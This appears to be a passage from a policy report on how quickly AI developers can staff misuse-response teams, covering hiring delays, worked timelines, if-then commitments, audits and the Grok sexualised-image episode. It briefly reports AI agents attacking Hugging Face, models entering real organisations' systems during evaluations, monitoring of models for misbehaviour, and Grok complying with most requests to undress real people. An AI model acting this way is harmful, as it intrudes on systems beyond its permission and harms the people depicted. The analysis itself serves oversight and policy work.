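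*Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) explains the reasoning behind Brooks' law before rejecting most of it. Ten people can pick cotton ten times as fast as one because they hardly need to talk to each other. Programmers do need to talk, and the number of possible conversations grows faster than the team, from 10 pairs among five people to 45 among ten. Newcomers also need training, and their trainers get less done in the meantime.

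Some misuse work is easy to divide. For example, reviewers can split a queue of flagged accounts and work through their shares separately. Investigating a single network is harder to divide, because a payment card that one investigator finds may change what another should look for.

How much training slows a team depends on how much time the trainers lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five investigators each spend half their time for three months training one newcomer. The team loses 7.5 person-months of work. Once trained, the five newcomers add five person-months every month, so they make up the loss in another month and a half. Hiring them would therefore reduce the total work done on any emergency that lasted less than four and a half months.

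McConnell's main objection is that experienced staff rarely lose so much time to training. If the five investigators spent only a tenth of their time on it, the newcomers would make up the loss about nine days after their training ended. He also argues that the law applies only in the last phase of a project, when newcomers have no time left to become useful. A developer that starts hiring during an incident may be in that position.

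Studies of software teams partly support Brooks's law. Bertrand Meyer (Communications of the ACM, 2019) thinks the law mostly describes bad management. He cites a survey of studies in which extra staff and money could shorten a well-planned software project, but never by more than 25%.

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote et al., 2022) examined a very large set of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that output per person fell as teams grew. This is weaker than Brooks's claim, since a bigger team can still produce more in total. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), however, describes a study in which the output of open-source projects grew faster than team size, although the effect declined in teams of more than ten.

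Speed may also reduce quality. QSM, a company that sells software for estimating projects, found that projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average but cost more and had lower quality. In a response team, poor quality would mean more wrongful bans and more missed accounts. Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* used a computer simulation and found that turnover, hiring and the time newcomers need to settle in could add as much as 40 to 60% to a project's cost and duration.

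None of this research covers people who investigate misuse. It supports the modest claim that doubling a team's staff will not immediately double its output, but not a general rule that late recruits make a team slower.

### What builds up only with time

The premise about trust and records is closer to an idea from business strategy. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, compare a company's know-how to the water in a bathtub. The company can open the tap wider at any moment, but the tub takes time to fill, and some water leaks out. Similarly, an AI developer can raise its hiring budget at any moment, but trust and experience build up gradually and can be lost.

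They call the penalty for hurrying *time compression diseconomies*. If a company spends twice as much on research each year for half as many years, its total spending is the same but it ends up knowing less. Likewise, business students may not learn as much in one year as in two, even if the school doubles everything else.

Dierickx and Cool also write that some assets are easier to build if a company already has a lot of them, and that a shortage of one asset can hold back another. An investigator without searchable logs, for instance, gains little experience from cases. They add that assets decay. The contacts Anthropic and OpenAI made at the US government's testing office in 2024 may have decayed when its staff left.

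Trust is the clearest example of something a company has to earn over time. Anthropic found that its work with the American and British governments went best when the technical teams on both sides worked closely together. That is one participant's opinion, but it fits the slow growth of those arrangements. Past records are even harder to obtain when the need arises, because a developer can't buy back records it has deleted.

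Dierickx and Cool warn that many assets do not behave this way. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, tested the idea on 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010. Only 12% would have cost more if the company had hurried. On average, a company could have saved $6.3 million by finishing one month sooner.

This result does not refute the point about trust, because an oil platform does not depend on a security agency's trust. But it is a good reason not to assume that processes such as Anthropic's 20 months of preparation for ASL-3 had to take as long as they did.

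An entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* draws attention to cycle time and absorption constraints. Cycle time mattered for the nuclear filter that Anthropic built with the US government because each round of testing and correction had to finish before the next could begin. Absorption is a problem for a small team that has to train its own recruits. If each investigator can train one person in three months, a team of five needs nine months to grow to 40, even if it can pay all 40 from the first day.

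### Would everyone be hiring at once?

The premise about competition has less evidence behind it. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary from July, reported that Anthropic was hiring 32 specialists to prevent misuse, including nuclear and explosives work, cybercrime and fraud. This shows that one developer was hiring many people, but not that it was competing with others for them.

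A shortage is more plausible in biosecurity, where the same consultants have already worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a sudden alarm led every developer to raise its offers, the main effect would be to move specialists between employers.

Developers can recruit engineers from a much larger pool. After Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, one of its recruitment posts, *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, invited machine-learning specialists to apply with "No specific safety experience needed". Anthropic evidently expected to teach them the safety work, which it could do because it already had staff who knew it.

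### A worked timeline

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the delays combine. A developer with no response capacity sees the first sign of a dangerous capability and begins three tasks on the same day:

| Task | First step | Second step | Ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government channel | Hire a liaison lead, 3 months | Agree the channel, 9 months | 12 months |
| Investigation | Hire investigators, 6 months | Train them, 3 months | 9 months |
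| Records | Settle legal rules, 4 months | Build log systems, 5 months | 9 months |

The developer is ready when the slowest task is finished, after 12 months. If people can misuse the model after seven months, the developer will be unprepared for five months. If it had already agreed on the government channel, it would be ready after nine months, when the other two tasks are finished, and would be unprepared for two months.

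Now suppose the developer spends much more. Higher salaries cut the search for a liaison lead from three months to one, and for investigators from six months to three. Outside lawyers settle the rules in two months. Extra engineers finish the log systems in four months, close to the 25% limit that Meyer describes. Training still takes three months, and the government still needs nine.

| Starting position | Ready after | Gap with 7 months' warning |
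|---|---|---|
| Nothing in place | 12 months | 5 months |
| Nothing in place, extra money | 10 months | 3 months |
| Channel already agreed | 9 months | 2 months |
| Channel already agreed, extra money | 6 months | None, with a month to spare |

The extra money saves three months if the developer has a government channel and two if it does not. Without the channel, most of the money goes to tasks that would have finished before the wait for the government ended anyway. For example, hiring investigators three months sooner would not shorten that wait.

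The example may be too optimistic in assuming that the three tasks do not depend on each other, because investigators need records to practise on. If their training can't begin until the log systems are finished, they will not be ready until the twelfth month. Agreeing the government channel early would then not bring the date forward, and the developer would have to speed up the legal and engineering work instead.

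### Replacing the invented numbers

The public record supplies real durations for only some of these steps, and none of them measures quite the same thing:

| Step | Invented | Nearest real case | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree a channel | 9 months | About 12 months to draft the Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Covered several rival companies, not a government |
| Hire investigators | 6 months | About 7 months for Anthropic's cyber investigator listing | May have led to several hires |
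| Train investigators | 3 months | About 3 months from Ben Nimmo joining OpenAI to his published findings | He already had a decade of experience |
| Hire a liaison lead | 3 months | None published | |
| Settle legal rules | 4 months | None published | |
| Build log systems | 5 months | None published | |

If we use the real cases instead of the invented ones, the channel would take 15 months to set up, including three to hire the liaison lead, and the investigators would take ten months. Seven months' warning would leave a gap of eight months, or three if the channel already existed. These figures are too rough to plan around, but they do not suggest that the invented timeline was unusually slow.

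Other cases were much faster. OpenAI found a contact at the Canadian police within days of the Tumbler Ridge attack, and the US government announced Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, six weeks after the president ordered it. A developer may not need nine months to find someone who will answer an urgent call, but it is more likely to need that long to set up an arrangement that covers secret information, legal protection and what the recipient may do with a report.

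The liaison lead may not be a bottleneck either, because a senior employee could start talks with the government while the company looks for a permanent lead. In the original example, this would shorten the timeline from 12 months to nine without any hiring.

### How much warning did OpenAI have?

OpenAI's ratings of cyber capability give a rough idea of how quickly a danger can grow. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, describes the model's launch as the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated a later model, Astra, as "Critical". At that level, with the right tools and access, a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

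The interval was 208 days, or nearly seven months. It is tempting to treat this as the warning time for dangerous cyber capability, but the answer changes with the choice of start and end:

| Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes its framework for rating dangerous capabilities, December 2023 | First launch treated as "High" in cyber, 5 February 2026 | About 26 months |
| First launch treated as "High" in cyber, 5 February 2026 | Astra rated "Critical", 1 September 2026 | 208 days |
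| OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is "Critical", 7 August 2026 | Astra rated "Critical", 1 September 2026 | 25 days |
| OpenAI expects "High" in biology, 18 June 2025 | ChatGPT agent treated as "High", 17 July 2025 | 29 days |

A careful developer could have started building this capacity well before February. In an earlier safety report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI said it expected models to reach "High" in cyber "in the near future". According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*, the next Codex model still did not reach that level. OpenAI applied the rating to GPT-5.3-Codex in February as a precaution, still without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

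A developer that waited for stronger evidence would have had much less time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before, after evaluations "over the past few days".

Neither rating marks when people could first misuse the capability. OpenAI rated Astra before releasing it and planned to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. But harm can also come before a threshold is reached. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before OpenAI had rated any model "Critical", and Astra was not involved.

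The warning time can also be shorter than any gap between ratings. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that users may discover new ways to extend a released model, for example by connecting it to other tools, far faster than a developer can build a new one. In one of their invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. This makes software agents practical for the first time, and some customers use them for political destabilisation and to steal trade secrets. Because the company released no new model, it would have had no new test results to warn it.

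OpenAI used the months between February and September to improve a system it already had. Its February announcement, quoted in Fortune (2026), listed threat intelligence among the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. By September, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in its tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Engineers can evidently make large improvements in that time, but the tests don't measure how many investigators OpenAI could have hired and trained.

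### Buying time by waiting

A developer also has some control over how long the warning lasts. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. After the Hugging Face attack, it also stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

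A serious objection to the argument against hiring late is that if a developer can keep a model private until its investigators are ready, the warning time can be as long as the lead time. A partial release also helps, because investigators have far fewer people to watch when only a small group of approved testers has access.

But each week of delay is expensive for a developer, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. In the invented example, the developer would have to hold the model back for five months instead of several weeks. It also controls only its own model, so if a rival releases a similar one, or somebody publishes one that anyone can copy, the danger arrives while the developer is still hiring. Holding its own model back would still keep the developer's users protected and leave fewer people to investigate.

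### Renting and borrowing expertise

A developer can pay consultants a retainer, a fee for being available when needed. If it signs the contract before the emergency, it avoids months of searching for a specialist. It still needs legal rules and secure access to users' conversations, and the consultants will need some time to learn how the product works. In the worked example, hiring consultants who could start immediately would not help the developer finish any sooner, because the records would still take nine months and the government channel 12 months.

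A retainer can guarantee a response time, but a small firm may be unable to meet it if all its clients call in the same week. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how quickly consultants on retainer began work on a misuse case.

OpenAI borrowed threat intelligence from Microsoft. In February 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the two companies had stopped five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the company's threat intelligence staff were tracking more than 300 hostile groups, including 160 associated with states.

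A new team at OpenAI could not have built up that knowledge in a few months. Much of what the five groups did would have looked ordinary to anyone who did not know who they were. One group linked to China, Salmon Typhoon, translated technical papers and asked for help with code. Another, linked to Russia, researched satellite communications and radar imaging.

Microsoft's help removed part of the delay in building up records of past attackers. OpenAI still had to examine and close accounts on its own platform, which it could do because it already had an Intelligence and Investigations group. Microsoft could help because the companies' existing partnership covered security. A developer without such a partner would first have to find one and agree on terms.

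Knowledge from outside organizations is most useful against groups that those organizations already track. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) acknowledged that its investigations "benefit greatly" from other companies' work. But a record of 300 hacking groups would do little to identify a scientist who uses an AI model to redesign a toxin and has never attacked a computer.

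### Buying a whole team

A company with a very large budget can buy an existing incident-response and threat-intelligence firm, as Google did with Mandiant, which investigates computer break-ins and tracks the groups behind them. Google announced the purchase, worth about $5.4 billion, in March 2022 and completed it that September.

Buying a company avoids two delays, because its staff already know how to work together and bring years of records about attackers. But the purchase itself takes time. In this case it took about six months, so a developer with seven months' warning would have had one month left to give the new staff access to its systems and teach them its rules.

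A developer that buys an incident-response company would still lack a history of its own users, and government officials who trusted the acquired company may need to negotiate again with its new owner. There are also few companies to buy. Mandiant had spent years investigating cyberattacks, a service that many organisations need and pay for. No comparable market exists for investigating the biological misuse of chatbots, so a developer may not find an experienced team for sale.

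### Moving employees from other work

When its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences in early April 2026, Anthropic moved existing staff into the work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that roughly 150 product engineers had switched to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

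Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their usual work, and most had done so by early summer, perhaps two or three months after they began. Anthropic did not have to wait for job applications, notice periods or background checks, and the engineers already knew its systems. They reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive data, blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters by default and retired old infrastructure.

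Anthropic added a large number of people to urgent work, and most teams met their goals within months. This is some of the best evidence against a strict reading of Brooks's law. However, Anthropic did not publish how much time experienced security staff spent helping the added people, so outsiders can't tell how efficient the move was.

The engineers could take on this work because it was close to their own. In the worked example, moving them could shorten the five months needed for log systems, but it would not recover deleted records of past misuse. They also could not assess a virus experiment or make a foreign police force trust the company.

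A surge can also miss the most urgent problem. Anthropic acknowledged that the spring effort had overlooked its evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. In three such evaluations, dating back to April, its models entered real organisations' systems. A developer with few investigators may not know where the danger is, and so may direct a surge to the wrong place.

### Can AI systems do the triage?

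Software can review far more conversations than people can, and developers don't have to recruit it. OpenAI was using its own models to pursue leads in February 2024. In August 2026, it described automated investigators that examine its models' behaviour during training and testing. They pass serious alerts to staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

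That system monitors OpenAI's own models, so it is only indirect evidence about customers. But it shows that a fast automated system can still require someone who is awake, qualified and authorised to decide within half an hour. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring also used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it used software to check the simulated tasks it trains its models on. The software sped up the search for faults, but a person had to judge each flagged task. By spring 2026, faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them, and Anthropic stopped changing the tasks for about a month. Some reviewers also dismissed correct alerts as false alarms.

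The same could happen with misuse. A model that flags ten times as many suspicious biology conversations helps little if the same two specialists have to review them all. The developer could let the software ban more users without review, but it would then need more people to handle appeals. Sending police to someone's home based only on a software decision would also be unwise.

The best argument for automation is that it may improve as the danger grows. A model that can help a scientist redesign a toxin may also be able to help a reviewer understand why such a request is worrying. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work". If that happens, a few experienced investigators might handle a caseload that now needs dozens, and the months it takes to hire and train more would matter much less.

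The developer would still have to show that the automated reviewer was reliable, which for biology currently means asking experts to label difficult examples. A better model would not speed up a government's approval of a secure channel, and it could not search conversations that the developer had deleted or agreed never to store.

### How far should "cannot" be weakened?

Suppose the developer in the worked example uses every substitute. A senior employee opens talks with the government on the first day, consultants take the early cases, reassigned engineers build the log systems, and software sorts the alerts. Investigators and records could then be ready within about six months, but the government channel would still take nine, leaving a two-month gap.

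Developers can hire engineers, translators and reviewers of simple cases late. Facebook, for example, assembled nearly 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers in about seven months. Experienced investigators and biologists are harder to add quickly, though contractors and software can greatly increase what a small team can handle. Records that a developer never kept are almost impossible to obtain afterward. A developer with only weeks of warning also generally cannot reach agreements with governments in time, unless it is willing to hold back its model until they are signed.

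The quickest responses on record all relied on arrangements that already existed. Microsoft could help OpenAI because the companies were already partners, Anthropic's engineers joined an existing security effort, and Gold Eagle used a platform that the government already ran. No leading AI developer is publicly known to have waited for a dangerous capability to appear before trying to hire its first response team.

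## How much should be built before the need is proven, and can outsiders check it?

Most leading AI developers already employ some response staff, so they must decide how far to expand before the need is proven. A developer can hire a full team in advance. It can keep a small core of specialists and contract for extra help. Or it can write an expansion plan and act on it only when tests show that a model has become more dangerous.

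### Waiting for a test result

Expansion plans tied to tests resemble the if-then commitments described in Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those protections are missing. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

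In his main example, the trigger is a model that could give a malicious person without relevant expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%, for someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

Many developers have adopted versions of this idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies' policies and found that nine set capability thresholds and nine gave conditions for halting a release. Nine also stated when or how often the company would test its models, which matters because a threshold is of little use if nobody regularly checks whether a model has reached it. The policies of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI did not state this.

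These policies mainly promise filters and better protection against theft of the model. A developer could tie hiring to the same triggers. For example, it could promise to employ four biologists and test its government contacts before it releases a model that reaches its biological threshold.

Such a plan avoids a delay only if the time between the trigger and the danger is long enough to test the model, make a decision, and finish hiring and training. In the worked example of a developer that spends heavily, preparations took ten months from nothing, or six if it had already agreed a government channel. The table adds one month for testing and deciding:

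| Starting position | Ready after the trigger | Delay needed if danger follows in 7 months | Delay needed if danger follows in 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in place | 11 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| Government channel already agreed | 7 months | None | 6 months |

About seven months passed between OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" cyber ratings in 2026. OpenAI gave about one month's notice before it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology.

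Karnofsky proposes that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near, instead of waiting until it is clearly present. The Frontier Model Forum reports that several companies' cyber policies already have tiers that require action well before the risk becomes intolerable. But many of their thresholds depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum considers it an open question how much evidence should be required to show that one has been crossed. A developer could use up much of its buffer arguing about whether a threshold had been crossed.

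If the buffer is too short, a developer has to make up the remaining time by keeping its promise to delay the model. Such promises have become less dependable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. Karnofsky had expected early commitments to include such escape clauses. A hiring plan that relies on a pause could therefore fail during a race between developers, when dangerous capabilities may also arrive fastest.

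If-then commitments may be more useful for deciding when to hire. Karnofsky suggests that a company forecast when its models will reach a commitment's trigger and work backwards to decide when its teams need more people. He quotes Anthropic's statement that several teams, including trust and safety, "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. A company that does this starts hiring based on the forecast and uses the test result to check it.

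Capability tests would still miss many of the harms that response teams handle. Karnofsky thinks these commitments suit dangers that a developer can prevent, but that noticing and reacting may work better for harm that builds up through many smaller incidents. Fraud and influence operations cause this second kind of harm. Testing a model won't reveal a new scam network, so a developer needs response staff to find one.

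### The cost of a small core

A small core team, with at least one experienced person in each main skill, could start on the work with the longest lead times, such as keeping records, agreeing legal rules and building government contacts. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that early release and iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. He was writing about risk management in general, but a response team could also start small and find the faults in its procedures while it had few serious cases.

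A core team of 12 people would cost about $2.8 million a year in base pay, using the midpoints of salary ranges that OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised. The team would have five on-call analysts (enough to staff one post around the clock), four investigators, two weapons specialists and one person to handle police contacts. Benefits, company shares, managers and software would cost extra. A team five times as large would cost nearly $14 million a year in base pay, more than the $10 million annual budget of the US government office that tests AI models.

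The largest developers can afford either team. A company with a few dozen employees can't sensibly hire 12 people for this work, so it would have to rely more on contractors.

The harm to public bodies when developers hire away their specialists is harder to measure. If six developers each hired two biologists, they would take 12 people from a small field, while a shared group of four or five consultants might be enough for routine work. Each developer would still need someone on staff to make the first judgement in an emergency.

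A larger team also puts users' privacy at greater risk, because it can read more of their conversations. Staff might mistakenly refer users to the police, and managers may extend monitoring meant for terrorism to lesser offences once they have enough staff. A developer could make this visible by publishing how many conversations its employees opened and what share led to action. A low share might mean that its filters were sending staff too many innocent conversations.

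### Does everyday misuse keep the team in practice?

Response staff have plenty to do between emergencies. Anthropic bans tens of thousands of accounts a day, and its investigators also deal with hacking, fraud and influence operations. This work gives them practice for rarer cases, such as the mosquito-borne virus case, in which Anthropic's staff had to trace a covert platform and its users much as they would in a fraud case. The routine work therefore justifies most of the cost of investigators, engineers and on-call staff, even if nobody ever tries to build a weapon.

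That argument is weaker for biologists. Anthropic's September 2026 report included only five biological cases. The company probably examined more, but even if four reviewers shared 20 serious cases a year, each would handle only five. Practice on scams would not make up for so few cases, because it does not teach reviewers about viruses.

Biologists who review possible misuse also get less feedback than fraud teams, which can hear from victims and see banned scammers return with new tricks. If a developer bans a scientist, it may never learn whether the research was for a vaccine or a weapon, so its reviewers can repeat the same mistake for years.

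Between cases, biologists can label test examples, revise the filters' rules and assess researchers who ask for exemptions. This work makes their salaries easier to justify, but it doesn't prepare them to decide whether to call a government in the middle of the night with incomplete information. They would need to practice that decision in exercises based on invented cases.

### What developers disclose

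In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for public information on how developers report serious incidents and when they would notify a government. It found no reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. California has since begun to require reports of certain incidents, so that finding may be out of date.

The table combines the institute's findings with documents published in 2026. The commitments to governments date from late 2025 and may have changed.

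| Developer | Published information on misuse | Notifying governments | Answered the institute's 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular case reports; totals for bans, appeals and reversals | Promised if a model needs more than basic protections | Yes |
| OpenAI | Regular case reports; government data requests; police referrals for one quarter | No commitment found on model capabilities; says it reports imminent violence to the police | Yes |
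| Google DeepMind | Report on misuse of Gemini, January 2025 | Aims to share information on serious unmitigated risks | Yes |
| Meta | Quarterly reports on its social platforms; none found on its most advanced models | No commitment found | Yes |
| xAI | None found | No commitment found | No |
| Z.ai | None listed | Chinese law requires reports; the company says it has 24-hour government contacts | Yes |

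Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to report unlawful content and misuse by users to the authorities. The rules apply to DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither of which answered the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They are mainly about controlling information, so complying with them does not show that a company could recognise a weapons project.

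Z.ai told the institute that it had a named incident commander and could roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had tested this within the past year. The 2026 index credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" but gave it a D for information sharing. OpenAI rolled back a model in a real incident when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. That is better evidence than a test nobody outside the company saw, although withdrawing a model requires different skills from investigating a user.

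A company that publishes nothing may still have a good team. Google owns Mandiant, and Meta has investigated influence operations for years, so both may be able to do far more than their AI disclosures suggest. But outsiders have no evidence of how ready either company's staff are for AI misuse, so they should not assume the staff are ready.

### Grok's sexualised images

In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built its image-editing tools into his social network, X. Users began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to "undress" photographs of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

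*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported several signs that xAI had little safety capacity. Its AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at rivals. Three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers about sexual images, but struggled to work out which xAI team to contact. KEYT, a California television station, reported that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted publicly.

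The job of xAI's safety team was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so we can't infer from its size how many people at X and xAI handled sexual images.

X's safety account warned on 4 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out*. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that ten days later, xAI said it had introduced "technological measures" to stop Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok refused illegal requests, and that the company immediately fixed any weakness hackers exploited. The Post found that users in the United States could still create images of real people in revealing clothing in the separate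 Grok app.

The block came 16 days after the start of the estimate period, but the problem was much older. A June 2025 post on X about Grok's edits of real women had received more than 27 million views. The company therefore had about half a year to act.

A staff shortage can't fully explain that delay. According to the Post's sources, xAI had loosened its rules on sexual material by the summer, and one worker estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. A former employee quoted by The Decoder said Musk had pushed for fewer restrictions because he saw safety measures as censorship. A larger team with the same instructions might have changed little.

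Later events are better evidence that xAI had too little capacity. After the crisis, it advertised for more safety staff and a manager to handle contacts with the police. Months later, journalists still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. By then xAI said it had safeguards against such images, and the material disappeared soon after the journalists asked about it. The company had apparently failed to find images that it was willing to remove.

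### Figures an outsider could check

A developer could publish evidence of its readiness without revealing how its detectors work. No law or industry standard sets the following measures. They come from the failures and delays in recent cases:

| Measure | Figure to publish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from flag to human review | Median and slowest tenth, for each type of harm | Staff could clear the easy flags first |
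| Time from finding to notification | Dates of the first review, the finding and the first notice | The company decides when a suspicion becomes a finding |
| Night and weekend cover | Hours when nobody on duty could ban a user, call an authority or reach a biologist | Someone may be awake but lack authority |
| Posts filled | Posts planned, filled and abolished | Abolishing a vacant post improves the share filled |
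| Results of drills | Cases missed and the time taken at each step | Staff may know the date in advance |
| Overruled advice | How often managers rejected a recommendation to restrict or report | Staff may stop making recommendations |

OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal shows why the dates matter. If OpenAI had counted only from the end of its investigation, it could have called its notification prompt. Measured from when OpenAI first recorded the incident, the delay was at least 29 days.

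In both the Grok and Tumbler Ridge cases, former employees or unnamed sources said that staff had raised concerns and their superiors had not acted on them. The figures on overruled advice would have been useful there, because headcounts and review times would not have revealed that.

For rare biological cases, a developer may have too few real examples to calculate a meaningful average response time. An auditor could instead plant invented conversations in the review system, including some at weekends, and time the response. A few executives would have to know about the test so that nobody sent a false warning to a government. The test would need to cover both the filter and the people who receive its flags.

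One successful exercise would prove little. A team that misses one planted case in five on average still has about an 11% chance of catching ten in a row. The auditor would need to repeat the test over several years, varying the cases so that staff don't learn to recognise them.

### What the planned audits and reports would reveal

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large developers of advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York do not require such audits.

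According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. These controls include the authority of senior staff, so an audit might reveal that the person responsible for safety could not act without permission.

Whether an audit would reveal slow reviews depends largely on what the developer has promised. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the topics that a framework must cover, including catastrophic risks, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal governance. If a developer promises in its framework that a biologist will see every serious flag within four hours, the auditor can check the records against that promise. If the developer promises only to monitor misuse, the auditor may find that it complied even though some flags waited for a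 week. Similarly, an audit would reveal vacant posts and the state of weekend cover and drills only if the framework mentioned them or the auditor treated them as internal controls.

The public will see much less than the auditor. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit, and gives the state the full report on request.

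The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The 72 hours start before the company has finished investigating, which could discourage delays like the one in Australia. But the requirement covers only critical incidents, and the law exempts some information from public-records requests.

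Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must give the authorities a timeline of each serious incident, an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Regulators could use the timelines to compare companies' response times, even if the public never saw them.

Employees may expose a weak team before an auditor does. SB 315 requires large developers to let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. Developers must also update the person who complained every month and give directors a summary every quarter. The public learned the size of xAI's safety team from people who spoke to a newspaper rather than from anything the company published.

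OpenAI's first six-monthly Community Safety Report should come out in early 2027, well before the first Illinois audits, and cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will describe how OpenAI detects, investigates and responds to violence and similar harm, and include anonymised cases and "relevant data". OpenAI has not said which data, so it has not committed to publishing review times, weekend cover, vacancies or drill results.

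Outsiders could still learn from the anonymised cases if OpenAI dates each flag, human review and police referral. OpenAI left such dates out of its account of the Cambodian scam network.
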